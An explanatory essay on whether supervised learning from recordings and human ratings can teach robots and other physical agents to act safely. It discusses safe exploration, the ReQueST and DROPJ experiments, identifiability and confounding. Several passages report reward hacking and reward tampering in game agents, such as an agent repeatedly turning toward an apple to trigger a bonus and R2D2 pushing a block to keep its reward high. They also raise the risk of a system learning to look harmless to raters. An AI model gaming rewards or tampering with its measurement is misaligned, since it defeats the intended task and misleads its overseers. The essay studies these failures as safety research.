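# Can supervised learning on large datasets teach a physical agent to act safely?

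## The claim and the terms it needs

Safe learning for physical agents is the study of how robots, cars and other machines that act in the world can learn their tasks without causing accidents in the process. For example, a household robot carrying a cup of hot tea past a child must predict what will happen if it loosens its grip, turns too sharply, or stops suddenly when the child runs across its path. It must also treat a burn as far worse than tea on the carpet, as people do. Finally, it must use this knowledge to control its arm and wheels.

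A robot can learn such knowledge by trial and error, but it will eventually drop a cup and might hit someone. It can also learn from records, such as video of people carrying cups, logs from other robots, and people's judgements of what went well or badly. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that, with enough records, a machine could learn what is dangerous before it moves.

### Ways of learning to carry a cup

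Learning from records mostly means supervised learning, which fits a model to examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. An engineer might collect a million photographs of rooms, pay people to label each one "child" or "no child", and adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the labels. The network can then classify photographs that nobody has labeled. Labeling is slow and expensive, so engineers also use a variant called self-supervised learning, in which the correct output is a hidden part of the data. Video is plentiful and needs no labels for this, so they might hide the next frame of a video and train the network to predict it.

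The kind of model that supervised learning produces depends on what the examples pair together. If they pair a camera image and a motor command with the image a moment later, the result is a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the situation and, usually, an action. A world model approximates the dynamics of the environment, the rule by which its state changes when the agent acts. In symbols, it estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. If the examples pair a clip of behaviour with a person's rating of it, the result is a reward model, which scores situations or behaviour by how much people would approve of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a research direction based on reward models, in which the system learns a reward function from the user's feedback and a separate process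 trains the agent to score well on it.

The robot still needs a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. The shortest way to get one from records is imitation, which is supervised learning with the demonstrator's action as the right output. A robot that imitates careful people may carry cups carefully without any explicit estimate of what a burn is or how bad it is. The other way is to choose actions using a world model and a reward model together. Suppose the world model gives a 2 percent chance of tea landing on the child if the robot takes the direct route, and a 10 percent chance of a spill on the carpet if it goes round. If the reward model scores a spill at −1 and a burn at −500, the direct route has an expected score of −10 and the detour −0.1, so the robot goes round. An error in either model alone can reverse the choice. If the world model put the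 risk to the child at 0.01 percent, the direct route would score −0.05 and the robot would take it. The robot would also take it if the world model were right but the reward model scored a burn at only −2, because the direct route would then score −0.04.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent acts, receives a reward, and makes rewarded actions more likely. It gathers its own data through exploration, which means choosing its own actions, including ones whose effects it does not yet know. People, other robots or cameras gather recorded data before training starts, so the learner cannot influence what the data contain.

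### The safe exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed machine learning systems. It illustrates all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping so that it improves, but it could also try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The safe exploration problem is how an agent can learn what is dangerous without doing the dangerous thing.

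Common exploration methods do not address this problem. Under epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but with a small probability ε it takes one at random. A robot that picks ten actions a second with ε at 1 percent will make a random movement about every ten seconds, even if there is a child beneath the cup. Another method, R-max, treats untried actions as highly rewarding, which steers the robot towards the things it knows least about. Amodei and colleagues warned that more sophisticated strategies could be worse, because an agent that follows a bad plan for a while can do more damage than one that occasionally moves at random.

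Adding human feedback does not remove the difficulty. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that existing methods for training agents from feedback rely on a person to evaluate what the agent has done, so the agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can tell it the state is unsafe. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* likewise states that, without a nearly perfect simulator, a self-driving car must hit real obstacles to learn that collisions are unsafe.

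Designers can sometimes program responses to dangers by hand. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides its learned policy and gains height whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is not the case in a kitchen with a child in it.

People avoid many dangers that they have never tried out. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. For a robot, recorded data would serve the same purpose as the book. Their paper lists several possible approaches, including training on expert demonstrations, exploring in simulation, letting the agent roam only where even its worst action does limited harm (a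 quadcopter high above the ground, for example), and asking a person before any risky move. Asking a person has a practical limit, because the agent may make too many exploratory moves, or make them too fast, for a person to judge.

Learning from records is vulnerable to distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters in use. The cleaning robot may learn on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well and then use them in an office. If it has never seen a pet, it may try to wash an office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues worried most that a system in this position can be wrong with high confidence. They therefore wanted the model to often perform well in new situations and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

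Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in training and p* the distribution in use. If the right answer to a given input x is the same in both, and only the frequency of inputs differs, the standard correction is to weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). How well this works depends on what the records contain. Suppose a toddler is at the robot's feet in one of every 100,000 recorded clips but in one of every 100 moments in the home. Each toddler clip then gets a weight of 1,000, but a dataset of a million clips still has only ten from which the robot can learn how to act around toddlers. If no clip shows a toddler, there is nothing to weight. Amodei and colleagues added that nobody can test the assumption that the right answers stay the same, because the engineer does not have the right answers for the new setting, and so a failure may come without warning.

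### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that, given enough recorded data, an agent can learn the dynamics of the world and people's preferences well enough to act safely from its first movement, without dangerous exploration. The weak form is that the agent can learn most of what it needs from recorded data and the rest from a little practice under human supervision. The difference matters in practice because, under the weak form, someone still has to make the supervised practice safe.

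Amodei and colleagues thought that expert demonstrations might let an agent avoid exploration altogether, or could supply a baseline policy from which the agent would depart only slightly. They also thought that some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complicated situations perfectly.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, made a more ambitious case for learning from data. In 2019 Steven Byrnes argued that self-supervised learning might by itself lead to artificial general intelligence, and that this could be a comparatively safe route. A self-supervised system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. It has to predict, for example, that a falling rock in a film will stop at the ground, and that somebody who says he is about to sit down will probably look for a chair and not start dancing.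 If it does this well enough over a large body of human-made material, it should end up with one model that covers physical events and is also good at predicting how people behave and what they value. No designer has to write down a reward for each task. Byrnes also pointed to children, who learn a great deal by watching adults, and to babies, who come to understand much of the world before they can move well enough to experiment on it.

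This is close to the strong claim as far as learning goes, but Byrnes wanted the finished system to answer questions, and he tied its safety to a list of constraints on how people built and used it. He warned that using the world model to build a system that takes actions can easily become dangerous, and a robot is such a system. A critic in the comments replied that hard problems require searching through many possible plans, and that the search can find surprising solutions that no longer resemble the human behaviour in the training data. This objection applies to the tea-carrying robot when it compares thousands of possible movements in its world model, because the highest-scoring movement may be one that no person in the recordings made. Byrnes answered that search is an ordinary part of prediction and need not be dangerous. He later added a note that the direction no longer excited him.

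In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Rohin Shah (2020) reported that value learning looks hard because a system must separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. A reader asked in the comments whether supervised learning needed that separation. One answer was that supervised learning could produce a reward function that judges situations as well as a person does. An agent trained on it might do better than people if people are better at recognising good outcomes than at bringing them about. That condition seems plausible in the cup example, since a parent can see that the robot is passing too close without being able to program its arm.

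Another participant objected that labelling everything people care about costs too much. The reader replied that general AI was unlikely to arrive before supervised learning could work with far fewer labels. Better unsupervised methods would find the structure in unlabelled data, and people would then need only enough labels to identify which of the things the system had already found in the world was "human values".

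John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, estimated the odds that a similar idea would work. He argued that a model that predicts people well enough must contain human values in some form, but the designer still has to find them inside it. Neural networks often form a simple internal representation of a concept such as "tree", and Wentworth gave roughly a 70 percent chance that they would do the same for human values. Further training on people's feedback could then use that representation. But feedback is only a proxy for what people want. If raters watch the robot through a camera, the rule that best fits their ratings is "looks harmless on camera", and with enough accurate ratings the system may learn that rule instead of "does no harm". So the feedback has to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters produced it. Wentworth acknowledged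 that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance of working and the whole path about 10 percent.

These numbers are one person's judgement, and no experiment supports them. But the argument does count against a simple reading of the strong claim, because it describes a case in which more ratings make the result worse. John Maxwell, in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, was optimistic about research along these lines but doubted that there is one natural set of concepts, because different languages, cultures and academic fields arrive at different ones. In a discussion that partly prompted Wentworth's essay, Maxwell had also suggested handling ambiguous labels by having the system find cases where two readings of the labels disagree and ask a person about them. The whole debate was about values and did not settle whether records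 contain enough information about what a gripper does to a full cup.

### Four requirements

Whether recorded data can teach an agent to act safely depends on four requirements. The first is coverage, the extent to which the data contain the situations and actions the agent will have to judge, including bad ones. *Learning to Nudge* (2026), on robots that work in dense clutter, calls for both safe and unsafe actions in its simulated training data so that the model can learn where the boundary lies. The agent also needs to know what actions cause, so that it can predict the result of its own movement as well as what tends to come next in a recording of someone else's. Third, the data must contain enough information about preferences for the agent to rank a burn, a spill and a late cup of tea as people would. Finally, the agent must be reliable in rare events, such as a pedestrian suddenly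 jumping into the road. Shah noted that good data on such events are sparse, and the outcome may be a catastrophe, which Paul Christiano treats as something that must not happen even once.

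## Learning about danger from safe recordings and human ratings

In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and DeepMind built a method that follows the strong claim closely, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as fifteen seconds of play in a video game. The agent learns how its environment works from recordings, and what people consider dangerous from their ratings, before it starts to act.

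### How ReQueST works

Engineers first train a world model on recorded trajectories, then use it to generate imagined trajectories, which look like clips of an agent at work. People rate these clips, and engineers train a reward model on the ratings. The agent then plans with both models, much as the tea-carrying robot compared the direct route with the detour. A person can therefore mark a fall as bad without anything having fallen, provided the world model can generate the events leading up to it.

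Random actions mostly produce dull clips, and raters' time is expensive. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) therefore had a program search for four kinds of clips that would help train the reward model. Clips with the highest predicted reward could reveal bad behaviour that the model scored highly, a mistake that an agent would later exploit (known as reward hacking). Clips with the lowest predicted reward provided examples of danger. The program also looked for clips on which several copies of the reward model gave different predictions, and for clips unlike any that the person had already rated. In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward clips hurt the results most, because dangerous situations were otherwise rare in the training data.

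The clearest result in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) came from a two-dimensional map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner near the goal, so it had little reason to go near the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real movements failed 75 percent of the time. With ReQueST, the paper's method, ratings could cover any point on the map, and the agent never entered the trap. But the researchers had written the rule of movement by hand, so this task did not test learning dynamics from recordings, and a program stood in for the human rater. They did train a world model for the racing game, using random driving. They acknowledged that they had shown the method only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics.

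The agent chooses its actions by model predictive control. It imagines many action sequences in the world model and adds up the predicted rewards of each one:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H

Here r₁ is the predicted reward one step ahead, H is the number of steps in the plan, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. The agent carries out the start of the sequence with the highest total, observes what happened, and plans again. Small prediction errors add up over a plan, and replanning from a new observation removes them. The method doesn't require separately training a policy.

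### Apples near a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested the method with real people and a more complicated environment. They built a three-dimensional game in which the agent sees through a first-person camera and eats apples by walking up to them. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the agent moves on a platform without walls, and falling off ends the episode. The platform comes in three sizes, and the larger ones leave more room for error.

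Twenty contractors played for eight hours each and produced 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames. Their instructions were to stay away from the edge but otherwise explore as thoroughly as they could, including by walking backwards, looking at things from odd angles and sometimes ignoring the apples. An imitator would have learned little from such play, but a world model needs it because the planner will use the model to predict the results of many movements that a skilled player would never make.

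Contractors then rated imagined clips by drawing reward sketches, which are curves drawn with the mouse under a short video to show how well the agent is doing at each moment. On their scale, a view with no apple scored 0, a distant apple 2.5 and a very close one 10. The score had to drop to −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, even if an apple was right beside it. The instructions allowed no scores between 0 and −10. Contractors drew 500 sketches for clips of random movement and 200 for clips chosen for their high or low predicted reward. The 700 sketches took 10 person-hours, compared with 160 for the recordings.

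The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to one and stand there. To reward eating, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 points, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 (on a scale that now ran from −1 to 1) and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The drop was supposed to show that the apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it. The agent sometimes exploited this bonus, which did not come from human ratings, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and turning back to do it again.

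For each plan, the agent compared 128 random sequences of 100 steps, with γ at 0.99, and carried out the first 50 steps of the best one. It ate about two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half of its episodes. For comparison, the researchers trained R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, on the game's true rewards, which were +1 for an apple and −1 for a fall. R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to.

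ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training, and all of them happened when contractors made mistakes while recording. On these figures, the contractors still fell at least dozens of times. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent this, and they expected that more careful contractors would bring the number close to zero. These falls were harmless in the game, but if people recorded with a real robot, each fall would be an accident. The method therefore moved most of the remaining danger from the agent's training to the recording stage. This could still be worthwhile, since people already know what a cliff is, and more so if the recordings showed people doing work they would have done anyway.

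Poor predictions, as well as caution, kept the agent from eating the third apple. The predicted pictures were often blurry, apples appeared and disappeared, and in long predictions the whole scene could become a jumble of colours. The predicted rewards fluctuated with the pictures, and sometimes the bonus failed to trigger. The type of rating also mattered. When contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, as in the 2019 experiments, the agent barely managed one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples to learn the task from.

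In a second version of the game, the danger was that the agent might interfere with its own reward. The distance between two red blocks on the platform determined the reward that a trial-and-error agent received. If it pushed the right block, its reward stayed high whatever it did for the rest of the episode. R2D2 learned to do this and hardly performed the task. ReQueST learned its reward model from the sketches, in which contractors marked closeness to a block as −10, and its agent was the only one that could do the task. It touched the blocks more often than the other agent fell off the cliff, mainly on small platforms where they were hard to avoid. The result supports using ratings instead of a measured reward when the agent can reach the measuring device, although the contractors had been told in advance what to watch for.

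Rahtz and colleagues trained world models on increasingly large subsets of 100,000 random trajectories, and the prediction error fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The improvement levelled off near the full set, and the predicted images still had some of the same faults, so the researchers suspected that the network's design was at fault. Much larger models trained on video have since appeared. The reward model stopped improving after about 250 sketches. In this game, teaching the agent what people wanted took far less data than teaching it what its movements would do.

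Two details make the result weaker evidence about physical robots. Planning one episode, about 15 seconds of play, took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, and a robot carrying a hot drink cannot stop for a minute to plan each second of movement. The researchers had also hoped to check the finished agent inside the world model before releasing it, but the model was not accurate enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the "real" game, which, as they pointed out, nobody could do where a bad agent causes real accidents.

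### Comparing clips and giving reasons

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), at the University of Southampton and King's College London, introduced DROPJ in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. The method changes how the clips are produced and how people judge them. A person replaces the automatic search by playing inside the world model and deliberately driving into trouble. In their racing game, ReQueST's search took more than three minutes per clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips behind one of its best models, while the person needed five minutes. DROPJ's agents scored somewhat better than ReQueST's, but with ten test drives each, the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06). They drove on the grass about as much as ReQueST's agents did.

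Raters then compare pairs of clips. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the first and second clip. The standard preference model, known as Bradley-Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

p = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 3 and 2, p is about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model so that p matches the person's answer, a label μ between 0 and 1. For each pair, it minimises −[μ log p + (1 − μ) log(1 − p)].

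With ordinary preferences, μ is 1 if the rater prefers the first clip, 0 if the rater prefers the second and 0.5 for a tie, whatever the reason. DROPJ also records whether safety decided the choice. The rater first says whether each clip is safe. Suppose the first car stays on the road and the second veers onto the grass. The safety weight is 1, so μ is 1. If both cars stay on the road and the first gets further, the default weight applies and μ is 0.75. The loss for this second pair is lowest at p = 0.75, when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. For the first pair, no finite difference minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. When p is 0.5, this push is also twice as strong for the first pair as for the second.

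Kazantzidis and colleagues present a version of this argument as a proof that the reward model will put safety first. The argument shows that answers about safety have more influence during training, but it doesn't establish a limit on how often the trained car will leave the road. The simple scheme also gives μ = 0.5 whenever both clips are unsafe, so a wheel on the grass and a long drive across it count as a tie. This would make the scheme unsuitable for a robot that has to treat a burn as worse than a spill.

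The car had an overhead view of the track and had to cover as much new road as possible without driving on the grass. The researchers recorded 600 episodes of their own driving to train the world model, and a person made 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes. The planner tried 15 sequences of 15 steps and replanned every four steps. The researchers used a score only for evaluation, with 10 points for each new section of road and minus 1 for each step off the road.

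With the safety labels, the car slowed down before turns and almost always stayed on the road. It left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain preferences, whether those preferences excluded ties (p = 0.0036) or allowed them (p = 0.0215). It also covered less ground than the version that allowed ties (p = 0.0058). All three used the same world model and the same number of comparisons, so the difference comes from the labels. When a second person answered the same questions, the car trained on those answers scored about 2,086 points and never touched the grass. A car trained by trial and error with access to the true score reached around 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

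Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during DROPJ's training, but their count starts after the recordings were made, and some of the recordings show the researchers driving badly on purpose. Rahtz and colleagues did count their contractors' falls, so DROPJ's zero does not mean it was the safer method.

DROPJ's results fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted 60 percent of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road. It tolerated corruption of up to 10 percent of the answers about unsafe clips, but failed beyond 15 percent. The two human raters disagreed on only about 2 percent of the unsafe pairs that both had answered, which is well within that range. But both had skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, in some cases because the world model's output made no sense. The car kept driving well when the researchers changed the colour of the grass or of the road,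 but did much worse when they changed both. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned "stay on grey and avoid green".

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. Raters now named the most serious hazard in a pair, and each hazard had its own weight. The labels that favoured safety over progress no longer gave a clear advantage. They reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with grass and potholes. Lowering the weight on collisions from 1 to 0.98 led to more collisions, as expected, and also to more contact with potholes, because the crashes pushed the car into them. The researchers concluded that people should set such weights carefully when one kind of accident can cause another.

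### Whether the recordings must contain accidents

Kazantzidis and colleagues ask for recordings that include past failures or controlled unsafe behaviour, such as a vehicle that stops gently against a foam barrier. Rahtz and colleagues seem to have found that their agent did not need such recordings. They removed every trajectory in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained a new world model on the rest, collected new sketches and trained new reward models. The agent was about as safe as before in both versions of the game.

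The agent could learn to stay away from the platform's edge without predicting what happens beyond it, because raters gave −10 to being near the edge and the safe recordings contained many such moments. The knowledge that falls are bad came from the contractors. In the racing game, the grass itself was the danger, so raters had to see a car on the grass to reject it, and a world model that has never seen this may not be able to generate it. For a real cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues would count "close to the cliff" as the unsafe state, as in the sketches. Their experiments varied the number of recordings but not the share of failures in them, so their request is a reasonable precaution that they didn't test.

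*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) provides independent evidence for the precaution. It describes a world model whose training data never showed the robot entering the failure region. When used to predict such a move, the model predicted that the robot would teleport to a safe place. A planner that compares many action sequences could choose one that leads into the failure region because the predicted outcome looks harmless. The error does no damage while the agent stays within the strip that people have marked, but it could matter as soon as a bump or a slippery floor carries the agent outside it.

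Engineers can add a safety filter, which checks each planned action and replaces it if it looks dangerous. A filter that learns from the same world model inherits its mistakes, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that a model that underestimates danger can delay the intervention until it is too late. The paper proposes making the filter more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong, which requires the robot to be acting already. Caution can also block safe moves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can look identical in the compressed form that the model works with. The filter must then accept both or refuse both, and the paper proves a minimum share of safe moves that it must refuse to block every recorded unsafe move.

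Raters could compare clips from real recordings instead of imagined ones. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had people do this, then trained a policy without any further contact with the environment. A simulated robot learned to circle a maze even though no recording showed a full circuit. Using real recordings avoids the blurry pictures, but people can reject only the accidents that somebody has recorded. Shin and colleagues also found that, on many standard tests of learning from recordings, replacing every reward with zero gave results about as good as the true rewards did. Good behaviour on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned what people want. The block game is stronger evidence in this respect, because the blocks stood between the agent and the apples and the agent had to learn to avoid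 them.

All of these methods need people who can recognise danger. People can easily see that a cliff is dangerous, but Rahtz and colleagues thought that future systems might tamper with their surroundings in ways that no rater would notice. They also worried about a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens and can't be saved after that, so raters have no near-miss to mark. Engineers could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the world model generalises to porcelain. The robot might also do well enough by staying close to what it has seen succeed, which here means keeping the gripper closed. But it eventually has to put the cup down, which requires opening the gripper at the right moment.

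## What recordings reveal about the effects of actions

Before a robot opens its gripper over a stone floor, it has to predict what the movement will cause. Recordings can teach it to do this only if the people in them chose their actions in a way that separates the effects of those actions from everything else that was happening. Often they did not. A system with one variable can illustrate the problem.

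### Two trays, one set of recordings

Suppose a person carries a cup on a tray, and x is the tray's tilt in degrees. At each time step the person makes a correction u with the wrist, and the next tilt is

x′ = ax + bu

The number a determines how the tilt changes if nobody corrects it, and b determines how strongly a correction acts. In all the recordings, the person chooses the correction by the same rule, u = −0.7x. If the tray is top-heavy, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the next tilt is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. If it is self-levelling, with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, the next tilt is 0.85x − 0.35x, which is also 0.5x. On either tray, a tilt of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1.

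A learner can work out from these recordings that a − 0.7b = 0.5. Infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, and more recording only yields the same equation. Random jolts don't help, because the person responds to them by the same rule. Yet the trays behave very differently once the person stops correcting (u = 0). The top-heavy tray's tilt grows by 20 percent a step, so 1 degree becomes about 6 after ten steps and 38 after twenty. The self-levelling tray's tilt shrinks by 15 percent a step.

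Control engineers say that a and b are not identifiable from such data. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, warn that a fitting algorithm will return one of the systems that match the recording, often with no indication that others match it too. They also prove how much a recording can determine about a linear system measured without error. Suppose n numbers describe the state, but the starting point and the controls confine it to a k-dimensional part of the possible states. A sufficiently varied recording determines the dynamics inside that part exactly but leaves n(n − k) numbers undetermined outside it. A robot with 12 state numbers whose recordings stay within 9 dimensions therefore has 36 unknowns. New recordings reduce that number only if they reach directions that the old ones missed.

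A robot that imitates the person doesn't need to know a and b, because the rule u = −0.7x keeps both trays level. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) gives a larger example, an unstable system with two state variables and one control. Its recording covers two steps, giving four equations for six unknowns. These are too few to identify the system, but enough to find a feedback rule that stabilises every system consistent with the data.

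Planning is more demanding because the best rule depends on which tray the robot is holding. Suppose the penalty at each step is 0.56x² + u², where the first term is for tilt and the second for effort. The recorded rule is then the best one for the top-heavy tray, but the best rule for the self-levelling tray is about u = −0.4x. (The recordings don't settle the person's preferences either, because a penalty of 1.61x² + u² would make the recorded rule best for the self-levelling tray.) A robot that planned with the self-levelling model and put more weight on saving effort might reduce its corrections to −0.1x, and a top-heavy tray would then tip 10 percent further at every step. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) studies when changes in the dynamics that can't be detected under the best controller also change which controller is best. The answer determines whether the extra penalty from learning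 grows with the logarithm of the running time or with its square root.

### Nudging the tray

The person could make it possible to tell the two trays apart by adding a small random nudge d to each correction, so that u = −0.7x + d and x′ = 0.5x + bd. From a tilt of 8 degrees, a nudge of 1 degree leaves the top-heavy tray at 5 degrees and the self-levelling one at 4.5. If nothing else disturbs the trays, one nudge is enough to distinguish them.

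When random jolts disturb the tray, the person has to trade safety against time. If the jolts have a standard deviation of 1 degree and the nudges have a standard deviation of σ degrees, the standard error of the estimate of b after n steps is about 1/(σ√n). To reduce this to 0.1, which is enough to tell 1 from 0.5, the person needs about 100 steps with nudges as large as the jolts. On the top-heavy tray, such nudges double the variance of the tilt. Nudges a tenth as large raise it by only 1 percent, but the person needs about 10,000 steps. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a survey, reports that the error also shrinks as 1/√n for many linear systems with random inputs. It also describes systems whose controls affect some parts only indirectly, where the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

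The condition that the nudges satisfy is called persistent excitation. A control signal is persistently exciting of order r if no fixed weighted sum of r successive values is zero throughout the recording, apart from the trivial sum with all weights zero. To identify the tray, the recorded tilts and corrections must also vary independently of each other, which means that

(Σx²)(Σu²) − (Σxu)² > 0

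If u is always −0.7x, both products equal 0.49(Σx²)² and the difference is zero. Ulusarslan and colleagues showed that, in their noise-free setting, an input that is persistently exciting of high enough order guarantees the general form of the condition that this difference is not zero.

These nudges are exploration, and the system may be unstable. Moving the wrist entirely at random would also tell the trays apart, but the top-heavy one would soon tip over. Enqvist's university lectures, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, give this risk as a reason to keep the feedback controller running during experiments on unstable systems. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that adding a persistently exciting signal to such a loop can make the data informative enough to identify a common family of linear models, and its design limits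 how far the signal may disturb the output. The method needs a controller that already works. For a robot, this could be a rule learned from recordings, which fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

Recordings can also contain enough variation by accident. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström showed in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* that switching between different linear controllers can always make a system as identifiable as it would be without feedback. Suppose a second person carries the tray with the rule u = −0.5x, and the tilt shrinks to 0.7 of its size at each step. The recordings now give a − 0.7b = 0.5 and a − 0.5b = 0.7, so b = 1 and a = 1.2, and neither person did anything risky. A delayed reaction would help too, because the correction would no longer depend only on the current tilt. This is a good reason to collect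 data from many people with different habits, provided that their habits do not depend on something the sensors fail to record.

### Reasons that the sensors miss

Let w be a jolt that the person feels through the floor but that no sensor records. On the top-heavy tray, x′ = 1.2x + u + w. A skilled carrier cancels the jolt in advance with u = −0.7x − w, which gives x′ = 0.5x. The corrections now vary independently of the tilt, so the condition above holds. A program that fits a and b to the recordings gets a perfect fit with a = 0.5 and b = 0. According to this model, the tray levels itself quickly and corrections have no effect, so a robot using the model to minimize effort would make no corrections.

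Confounding occurs when a hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose people carry tea on 1,000 trips and a child is nearby on 200 of them. They hear the child and walk slowly on 180 of those trips, and they walk slowly on 40 of the other 800. Collisions happen only when the child is nearby, on 10 percent of fast trips and 5 percent of slow ones. The recordings will contain 9 collisions in 220 slow trips (4.1 percent) and 2 in 780 fast trips (0.26 percent). If the recordings have no sound to reveal the child, walking slowly appears about 16 times as dangerous as walking fast, although it halves the risk when a child is nearby.

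Causal inference uses different notation for the two quantities. P(collision | slow) is the rate among trips on which people happened to walk slowly, here 4.1 percent. P(collision | do(slow)) is the rate if somebody makes the robot walk slowly on every trip, here 1 percent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that observational data alone are almost never enough to answer all questions about the effects of interventions. A million more silent recordings would only make the estimate of the 4.1 percent more precise. To estimate the second rate, engineers could add a microphone or choose the walking speed at random, which would mean walking fast past the child on about half of the trips. A robot that learns by imitation can similarly mistake which cue prompted the demonstrator's action, and its small errors accumulate.

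### A combination lock

Recordings may lack the important events even when they include every relevant variable. For example, a lock might open only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options at each step and a wrong choice ending the attempt. A random attempt would succeed with probability 1 in 4¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Someone recording random attempts would need about a million to get one success on average, and about 3.1 million for a 95 percent chance of at least one.

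A learner that chooses its own actions and sees which choice was wrong can repeat the steps it already knows and try something new at the next one. With four options at each of ten steps, it needs at most 40 attempts to find the combination, or 31 if it infers the last option when the other three have failed. One recording of a person entering the correct combination is also enough to learn it.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. They consider environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Somebody chooses the rule for gathering data in advance, without knowing the environment, and cannot adapt it as results come in. The learner must then find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, with a probability of failure of at most δ. For any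 ε below ½, every algorithm that can do this in all such environments needs at least on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes. The lock has ten positions and one state for failure, so S is 11 and the exponent is 10. With δ = 0.05, the factor ln(1/δ) is about 3, which matches the step from one million to three million attempts. The bound holds even if actions always have the same effect. No rule for gathering data does better than picking every action with equal probability, and a simple algorithm comes close to the bound.

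The number of episodes needed stays manageable if either the number of states or the length of the task is small. It also drops sharply if episodes can start in any state. An engineer who could set the lock to any position would need to try only 40 combinations of position and choice. Xiao and colleagues considered this realistic only in a simulator, although a person can place a real robot in some awkward positions by hand.

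The theorem is about finding good outcomes, and what it implies for safety depends on how much harm an error does. If every wrong choice is a fall, the active learner may fall 30 times before it succeeds. Gathering the random recordings would be far worse, with about a million falls for each success. The demonstration involves no falls because the demonstrator already knows what to do, but the theorem assumes that nobody has this knowledge. Even an imperfect expert would help, since a person who knows the combination but chooses at random 10 percent of the time would still open the lock in about 46 percent of attempts.

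Xiao and colleagues observed that promising results in learning from recorded data almost always use data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they considered unrealistic. That assumption is more realistic for carrying tea, which most people do well. But they also proved that even when the recordings come from a good policy, finding a better one can still require an exponential amount of data. To halve the gap between the recorded behaviour and the best possible, a learner may have to discover a sequence of actions that the recordings hardly ever contain. Recordings of competent people are therefore more promising for a robot that only has to be as safe as those people than for one that has to be safer.

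### Training on another agent's experience

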